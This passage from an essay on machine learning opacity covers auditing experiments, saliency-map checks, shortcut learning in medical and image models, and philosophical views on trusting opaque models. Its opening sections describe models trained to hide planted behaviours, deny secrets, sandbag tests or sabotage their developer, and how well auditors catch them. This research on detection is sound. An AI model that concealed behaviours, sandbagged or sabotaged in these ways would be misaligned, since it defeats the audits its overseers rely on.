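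Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. But an auditor who finds the aim by searching the training data has read the text that put it there, and may still be unable to find it in the network. Anthropic also warns that it developed the agent on the same game and that the agent sometimes loses track of a long investigation in ways a person would not, so the 13% is a poor estimate of what people could do.

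### Fifty-six models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of models to compare the tools. They trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, or writing code that only appears to solve an impossible problem. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models. Half of the models learned from example conversations and half from documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit its behaviour.

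The auditor was again an AI agent, this time based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then named ten possible behaviours. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records of conversations by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
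| Unusual prompt formats, which the agent had to fill in itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same formats, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Steering, which pushes the model's activations in an "honest" direction | 22.3% |

Only the last of these tools needs access to the model's internals, and it made the agent perform worse. The steered models often generated false admissions of faults, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

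Other internal tools did better, but only on some models. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against admissions, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On those that received the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by more than three percentage points. How a behaviour got into a model also made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

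One of the behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one of these models, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. So the activations contained useful evidence. But the agent succeeded in 15 runs with a tool that only varied the prompts, which required no access to the weights.

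An auditor can also miss a behaviour when the tool provides evidence of it. On a model that cheated at programming tests, the autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might have made better use of the same feature, so the success rate depends on the model, the tool and the auditor together.

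*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) gave the auditor a much easier task. The researchers trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it, and told a small AI auditor what kind of secret to look for. Tools for inspecting the models' internals generally improved the auditor's guesses. The same tools gave almost no help on the model from before the secret was trained in, so the useful signal came from the planted secret. But the best methods that used only inputs and outputs worked better, with success rates above 90% for two of the three kinds of secret.

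Cywiński and colleagues suggest a reason why internal tools did worse. A model can decline a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations on that run. In network A, h2 is zero on three of the four inputs, and someone who watched only those three runs would see no sign that h2 detects the pair, even though the weights contain that property on every run.

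### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In practice, an auditor also has to recognise when there is nothing to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this with human auditors in a game at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they performed worse on certain tests than they could, and the other three were benign but could have harmless oddities.

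The auditing team had three or four people and 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and applied probes to the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, while labelling every model benign would have been correct for three. They flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbaggers.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the benign models too. Removing the sandbagging was therefore easier than identifying which models had been doing it. Removal may be enough for someone who only wants an accurate test score.

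Human auditors did much better when the models weren't trained to hide anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, prepared three models that openly sabotaged Anthropic and two that were benign. One person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the benign models. Five models are too few for a reliable error rate, but the contrast with the sandbagging game suggests concealment and decoys account for much of the difficulty.

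The most successful audit was of much smaller models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, started with eight models that predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. They made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a certain group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a particular age. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could choose inputs and see the predictions, but could not look inside the models. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each copy always agreed, so this amounts to finding 23 of the 24 flaws.

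The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check they had fixed in advance. Most of these were real but small, but about 15% of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. When there was a planted flaw, it was usually at the top of the auditor's list. That helps, but being at the top doesn't show that a problem was planted, because the auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw.

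The high success rate is a limited measure of opacity. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and people who knew what the flaws would be wrote a short program that found all 24. More importantly, Liu and Yang added each flaw to the model's output with a separate formula, so it was never in the weights. Their audit tested whether an AI can discover a property of input-output behaviour, not whether it can find internal causes.

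The auditor's tool wrote simpler formulas to imitate two unflawed neural networks. Its formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' scores when it had their weights, and 94.7% when it didn't. For this question about outputs, having the whole specification was therefore hardly better than being able to run the network.

### Explanations shown to a user

Most people who use a network never investigate it. They receive an explanation along with the answer, and for image classifiers this has often been a heat map, a copy of the picture in which the regions that supposedly mattered light up. Many methods start from slopes. If f is the network's score for "bird" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map shows ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Another common method multiplies this slope by the brightness itself:

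mapᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested such methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layers and working back towards the input. This erases what the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change completely, but some maps hardly changed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the results for a picture of a bird. The map of plain slopes changed a great deal, but the map of slopes multiplied by brightness showed the bird's outline throughout.

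For example, suppose an image has two black pixels (0) and one white pixel (1), and the slopes are 4, −3 and 2. Multiplying each pixel by its slope gives the map 0, 0, 2. If random weights change the slopes to −1, 5 and −3, the map becomes 0, 0, −3. Only the white pixel is nonzero in both maps, because any slope multiplied by zero is zero. The bird's outline in such a map may therefore come from the image rather than from anything the network has learned.

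In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on pictures with random labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) shows the resulting maps for a handwritten zero. Many of them looked sensible, although the network could do no better than guess. Only two of the methods fully passed both tests. For some of the others, numerical comparisons detected differences between the maps before and after randomisation that were hard to see by eye, so part of the problem was that people judged the maps by their appearance.

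A method that passes these tests responds to the network, but it may still not help anyone discover a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks that verifiably relied on an irrelevant cue. They tried three kinds of explanation: maps of the important parts of the input, tests for a concept in the activations, and lists of the training examples that most influenced an answer. None was effective if the user didn't already know the cue, especially when it was something like a blurred background, which has no particular location for a map to highlight. The maps also sometimes highlighted a cue that the network did not use.

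This result is more serious than the one from 2018, because a user who already suspects a cue can usually test it without an explanation, by removing it from the picture and rerunning the network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) does not accept so general a conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation on cues the user does not know about, and claims in its subtitle that some may be effective.

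In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied models simple enough to show in full. They varied how many features a model used and whether people could see its internals, then measured how well people predicted its output, how far they departed from its predictions, and whether they noticed its mistakes. Seeing the internals helped people predict the model's output but did not help them notice when it was wrong.

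People can be able to predict a model's output without noticing that it is wrong. Suppose a visible model prices flats at $3,000 per square metre plus $40,000 per bathroom. Anyone can work out that it will price a flat of 40 square metres with three bathrooms at $240,000. To see that this is a bad estimate, they also have to consider whether anyone would pay $120,000 for three bathrooms in a tiny flat, and nothing in the formula prompts them to do that. The model is transparent with respect to its outputs, but whether an output is wrong also depends on what people would pay for the flat. A study that measures only one of these abilities can therefore give a misleading picture of the other.

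### Planted properties and natural ones

All the audits depend on planted properties being roughly as hard to find as those that arise in ordinary training, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. In a first version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models on very little besides their secrets. This biased the activations towards the secrets and made one of them unrealistically easy to find with internal tools. They corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated text.

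Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks across 61 small models with about a billion weights each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They trained each quirk in several ways and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. Success at finding the quirks with internal tools still varied widely, so it depended on more than the strength of the behaviour. A quirk was often harder to find when they mixed it into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards. It was generally much harder still to find when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

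*How to train your model organism* (2026) examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens, a simple tool that reads off which words an intermediate activation favours, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). This doesn't fit the idea that crude training damages a model and makes its quirk stand out. It seems that no single feature of the training makes a property easy to find with every tool.

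Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour that models showed on real users' prompts, rather than planting any, and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short function, randomNum(max, min), as returning numbers from 2 to 9 when it would actually return 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the experimenters renamed the two parameters a and b, so the misleading names were evidently the main cause.

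They then gave an AI predictor the original conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some trials the predictor could also use one of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. Similar tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but here none improved on predictions made from the conversation alone, for either of the two models in the main test or with any of the three predictors.

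Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A planted secret often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can find it by looking for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural mistake is usually visible in the prompt, such as the word "max". The auditor still has to connect that word to the mistake, and the tools almost never showed the connection. The third tool describes activations in plain language, and its outputs stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

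This result is a serious reason for caution about the planted-property games, but it doesn't show that access to a network's internals is useless. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come too close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Yet most of the convincing findings about large models, including the swap from Texas to California, came from interventions. Internal tools also matter most when no change to the prompt would settle the question. In this test, changing the prompt could reveal every cause, so an auditor with access to the model would not have needed an internal tool.

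One team's failure to find a property also doesn't make the model opaque to everyone. The AuditBench agent found the scepticism about regulation once in 16 attempts, but found it 15 times in the same model when it used a different way of generating prompts. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate any detection rate from one team and ten models.

The detection rate determines how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden fault. Suppose that chance is 10% before the audit, and that the auditors never raise a false alarm. If they would find the fault 51.3% of the time, as the agent did on the easiest AuditBench models, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 5%. If they would find it only 22.2% of the time, as the agent did on the hardest, the chance is still about 8%. Nobody yet knows which of these rates is closer to the true rate for faults that arise in ordinary training,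 or whether the true rate is lower than both.

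## Cases from medicine and science: accurate outputs with unknown grounds

People sometimes discover faults that arise in ordinary training, and a few well-documented cases show how. In each, a model did well on the usual tests, but either nobody knew what its answers were based on or the basis turned out to be wrong.

### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

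The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset, neural networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features. The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky for real patients and used logistic regression.

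The reason was a rule learned by another method in the project, which was less accurate but produced rules people could read. According to this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher.

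Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 11% of the other patients die. The hospital's records contain the 5% and the 11% but not the 20%, so a model trained on them ranks patients with asthma as safer. If the hospital then sends them home based on this ranking, their death rate rises from 5% to 20%. Testing the model on more patients from the same records would not reveal the danger, since those patients also received intensive care. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) notes that predicting such patterns improves the model's test-set score. He adds that the same model would suit a health insurer, presumably because an insurer wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care.

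The researchers assumed the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have tested this by switching the asthma input on and off, and they knew of several possible repairs, such as retraining without the patients who had asthma. But they had no way to list the other dangerous patterns the networks might have learned. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

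Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Log-odds are another way to write a probability. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, and −2.2 means about 10%, close to the average risk here. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature. The age curve, for example, adds nothing at 70 and 0.35 at 86. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features and can be drawn as a heat map. The model could therefore represent exclusive or, but not an interaction that needs three features at once. It used ten pairs and reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The networks in the earlier study had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model gave up little or no accuracy.

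The asthma pattern appeared again, and this time anyone could remove it by deleting or redrawing one graph. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk, Caruana says he believes the 1990s network had also learned the chest-pain pattern.

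A doctor still needs medical knowledge to use such graphs. The graph for chest pain shows that the model lowers its risk estimate, but the doctor has to work out whether the condition or the treatment explains this.

### Tags on photographs of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers that did very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was an older kind of classifier that describes a picture by statistics of its small patches.

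To see which parts of a picture mattered, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the score for a label such as "horse", divides it among the units that contributed to it, and continues backwards until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the score:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

If a unit computes 3·x1 + x2 and its inputs are 1 and 2, its output is 5, and the simplest version of the method assigns 3 to the first input and 2 to the second.

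On pictures of horses, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the pictures had a small tag naming their source. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organisers and participants of the competition that used these pictures had overlooked the tags for many years. The paper calls such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that could supposedly count but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him.

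The maps alone would be weak evidence, because some kinds of map change little when the weights are random. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's score for "horse" and left the network's almost unchanged. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's output from "car" to "horse".

The network also had a fault, which the researchers had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 kinds of object. They found it only with a program that groups similar maps. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The network had come to use this padding to recognise aeroplanes, and its output changed considerably when they padded the pictures differently.

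The same program found four strategies in the older classifier. The classifier recognised some horses by the horse and rider, others by surroundings such as wooden hurdles, and the rest by the tag, with one strategy for upright pictures and another for wide ones. It therefore relied on the tag for only some pictures, as one would expect when most horse pictures had no tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude from the long delay that observing a model's behaviour is not enough to analyse it adequately. This goes a little too far, because the map led somebody to suspect the tag, but the Ferrari test is itself an observation of behaviour and needs no access to the weights.

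### Hospitals and race in X-rays

In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In the datasets people were using, the images with and without the disease came largely from different places. Suppose all the positive images come from hospital A and all the negative ones from hospital B. A network can then correctly classify every new image from these hospitals by recognising the hospital, but it would do no better than guessing at hospital C. It might recognise the hospital from, for example, the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side.

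DeGrave and colleagues' networks did very well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from elsewhere. Importance maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. A second network, which altered images until the classification changed, pointed to the same features. The researchers concluded that hospitals should demand this kind of investigation before they use such a system. They also warned that testing it at another hospital may not be enough, because the same shortcut may work there. For example, if both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a network that recognises the bed will pass both tests.

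The cue was harder to find in a 2022 study by Judy Gichoya and colleagues. They trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists are not known to be able to do, and the networks were highly accurate. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, such as differences in body mass, breast density and disease, but none accounted for the result. The networks even succeeded on images filtered so heavily that people could barely recognise them as X-rays.

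In 2024 William Lotter found a partial explanation. The networks' predictions of race depended on technical parameters, such as how the image was taken and processed, and these partly reflected biases in the original collections. The networks may also have used an anatomical cue. Because networks can predict race from the image, a hospital cannot prevent a diagnostic network from using race by deleting it from the patient's record, just as the bank could not rule out the influence of a postcode by deleting it if other inputs revealed it.

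### Whether reliability is enough

These cases suggest that people should find out what a model relies on before they trust it, but the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that this is not always necessary. In their view, called computational reliabilism, a person may justifiably believe a computation's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence that a process is reliable can come from tests of the program, comparisons with other models, the program's record of success and failure, and expert judgement. Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the view to medical AI in 2021.

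Philosophers have long recognised that scientists can trust a microscope without understanding how it works, as Doboszewski and Elder (2026) point out in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. Likewise, if a network has correctly classified a million similar pictures, that is a good reason to expect it to classify the next one correctly.

A model that gives good results "most of the time" does so only for a certain range of inputs and a certain use. The pneumonia networks reliably predicted who would die under the care hospitals were then giving. A defender of reliabilism can fairly reply that nobody had shown them to be reliable for deciding whom to send home. But nobody could have tested this directly without withholding care from patients who might need it, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical. The doctors therefore had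 to judge whether the networks would remain reliable in the new use, and to do so they needed to know whether the networks relied on something the new use would change.

Creel argues for transparency partly because it helps people detect artefacts, which are patterns produced by the data or the equipment rather than by the thing under study. The source tags, the blue padding and the hospital markers are all artefacts. A test set collected the same way as the training data contains the same artefacts, so a model that relies on them passes the test.

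### Results that can be checked by other means

Duede gives a more limited defence of opaque models. He argues that a network's opacity does no harm when scientists use the network only to get ideas and justify those ideas in some other way.

His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of a knot but did not know what it was. They trained a network to predict the signature, an algebraic property, from a knot's geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a connection probably existed. They then calculated how strongly the loss depended on each input and found that three inputs mattered most. The mathematicians used these three to define a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. They constructed counterexamples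 to their first version, corrected it, and proved a theorem that limits how far the slope can be from twice the signature. The proof does not use the network, so a fault in the network could not have made the theorem false, though it could have wasted the mathematicians' time.

In Duede's other example, a network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, against 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers compared its forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three quantities geophysicists had not considered relevant explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede holds that the theory improved by this finding stands on its own merits, whatever happens inside the network.

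That seems right, but the example is weaker than the one about knots, because a theory of aftershocks can't be proved and has to be judged by how well it predicts. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo reported that a logistic regression with only two fitted numbers predicted aftershocks about as well as the network. The network's success was evidence that the old theory left something out, but not that the missing part was complicated.

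Predicting protein shapes is a harder case for Duede's distinction. AlphaFold2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists often want the predicted shape itself, not just an idea to pursue. Duede cites an earlier version of AlphaFold as an example of a system whose outputs people treat as findings, and he thinks opacity prevents a proper evaluation of outputs used this way.

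Biologists can evaluate a protein shape predicted by AlphaFold2 without knowing how the network arrived at it. In CASP, a regular international contest, organisers compare predictions with shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold2 did far better than its competitors there in 2020. A laboratory can also measure a particular protein's shape if the answer matters enough, though this may take months or longer. AlphaFold2 attaches a confidence score to each part of its prediction, which researchers can also compare with measurements. The contest results are weaker evidence for predictions about proteins very different from those tested, so biologists who rely on such predictions have more reason to measure the shape in a laboratory.

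### Images of black holes

Doboszewski and Elder ask what would justify trust in an opaque method when direct measurement is impossible. They examine the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. The data are noisy and have large gaps, so many different images fit them, and an algorithm has to fill the gaps using assumptions. Neural networks could speed up this work, which has taken years. The image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 published in 2019 used data from 2017, and the image published in 2024 used data from 2018.

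Doboszewski and Elder propose that astronomers may trust such a method, even if nobody can follow it, under these conditions:

- The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- The researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
- They test the method where other methods have already given answers.
- If they use it beyond that range, its results agree with those of independent methods.

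They think the first three are enough for observing the same black holes again at a similar resolution, and they see little need for interpretable networks in that case.

One example is a search for asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Some 11,000 volunteers marked 1,488 trails, and a network trained on their work then flagged 2,487 more possible trails in the archive. Scientists checked these and confirmed 1,701, or about 68%. They didn't need to know how the network recognised a trail, because they could look at each image. However, they checked only the images the network selected, so they could identify its false alarms but not the trails it missed.

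Researchers trained a network on simulated galaxies, and it could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations, and a network trained on that second set failed on galaxies from the first. Because the networks are opaque, it is hard to tell which of the patterns they learned were specific to one set of simulations. Astronomers who applied either network to a real galaxy would not know whether the real universe was similar enough to its training simulations for the estimate to be reliable.

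The condition about independent methods is also harder to meet than it sounds. The PRIMO algorithm, which is not a neural network, has produced an image of the M87 black hole twice as sharp as the original. It learned what black holes look like from about 30,000 simulated pictures, and the researchers based the mass in these simulations partly on the original image. If the two images agree, some of the agreement comes from this shared assumption. The simulations of the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy have a more serious problem, because every one fails at least one of eleven observational tests. The scientists cannot tell whether the fault lies in the physics, the measurements or the calculation. Doboszewski and Elder consider this a more troubling form of opacity than anything inside a network, and any network trained on those simulations would inherit their errors.

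They do not extend their conclusion to every field. A wrong image of a black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a wrong decision may harm a patient or a defendant, who may also have a right to know the reasons for it.

### Models that people can read from the start

For decisions of that kind, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain black boxes and use readable models instead. She objected that explanations usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the outputs of the first. Doboszewski and Elder write that such a model shows one way the black box *might* work. Networks A and B are a small example of the problem, since each imitates the other perfectly on inputs that are on or off.

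Rudin applied this objection to COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a model that reproduced the program's scores to report that it was biased against Black defendants. Rudin replied that this model might not show how COMPAS itself calculates them. COMPAS has Burrell's first kind of opacity because the company keeps the program secret, and publishing a readable model would remove that opacity.

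Rudin also denies that a readable model generally has to be less accurate, though building one may take more work and more knowledge of the subject. The pneumonia model and the two-parameter regression for aftershocks support her view, but both start from quantities that already mean something, such as age or distance. A single pixel in an X-ray has no such meaning, so a readable model of X-rays would first need meaningful features, and finding those is much of what a deep network does. Whether a readable model loses accuracy probably depends on the task. Physicists who work with particle collisions expect some loss, while a study of star clusters found that readable models did about as well as existing methods.

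A readable model can also be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, which used 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, and they showed only the six that contributed most to the predicted risk for each of three patients. A doctor can check any one graph in such a model, but a dangerous pattern like the one for asthma may be in a graph that nobody checks.

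### The link between a model and the world

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that understanding is limited less by a model's opacity than by link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world.

Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coin on a board and no neural network. A coin moves only if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, yet after enough moves the board is segregated. Every part of the model is open to view, but it showed only how segregation *could* arise until researchers collected evidence about what people prefer when they move house.

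Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole should be biopsied. A second network, Deep Patient, predicts many diseases from medical records, but its designers suspected that it partly tracked doctors' earlier decisions to order a test. The third predicts sexual orientation from pictures on dating websites, with an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women given five pictures of each person. Its creators took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. Sullivan objects that the network also used grooming and conventions for dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones, and that other evidence counts against the theory.

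The comparison gives good reason to think that opacity is not the whole problem, because the three networks are about equally opaque but differ greatly in what people can learn from them. It does not show that opacity is harmless. If photographs of dangerous moles more often included a ruler, the skin cancer network might have learned to recognise rulers, and what doctors know about moles would then support a link that the network did not use. Sullivan accepts that researchers must rule out such cues, and suggests using importance maps to do so. To establish the right link, then, researchers need to know at least roughly what the network relies on, and they can easily miss this when they look at maps, as the padding around the aeroplanes shows.

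Boge argues that when a network finds a pattern scientists have no concepts for, there could be an unusually large gap between discovering the pattern and explaining it. The aftershock researchers avoided this gap because they could compare the network's forecasts with a list of known physical quantities. Gichoya and colleagues had a list too, but nothing on it explained how the networks recognised race. They could still confirm that the networks were accurate by checking every answer against what the patients had reported. A hospital can likewise compare error rates for each group to find out whether its diagnostic network treats patients differently because of race. But it needs to know more about the cue for race to predict whether those rates will stay the same when it buys a new X-ray machine.
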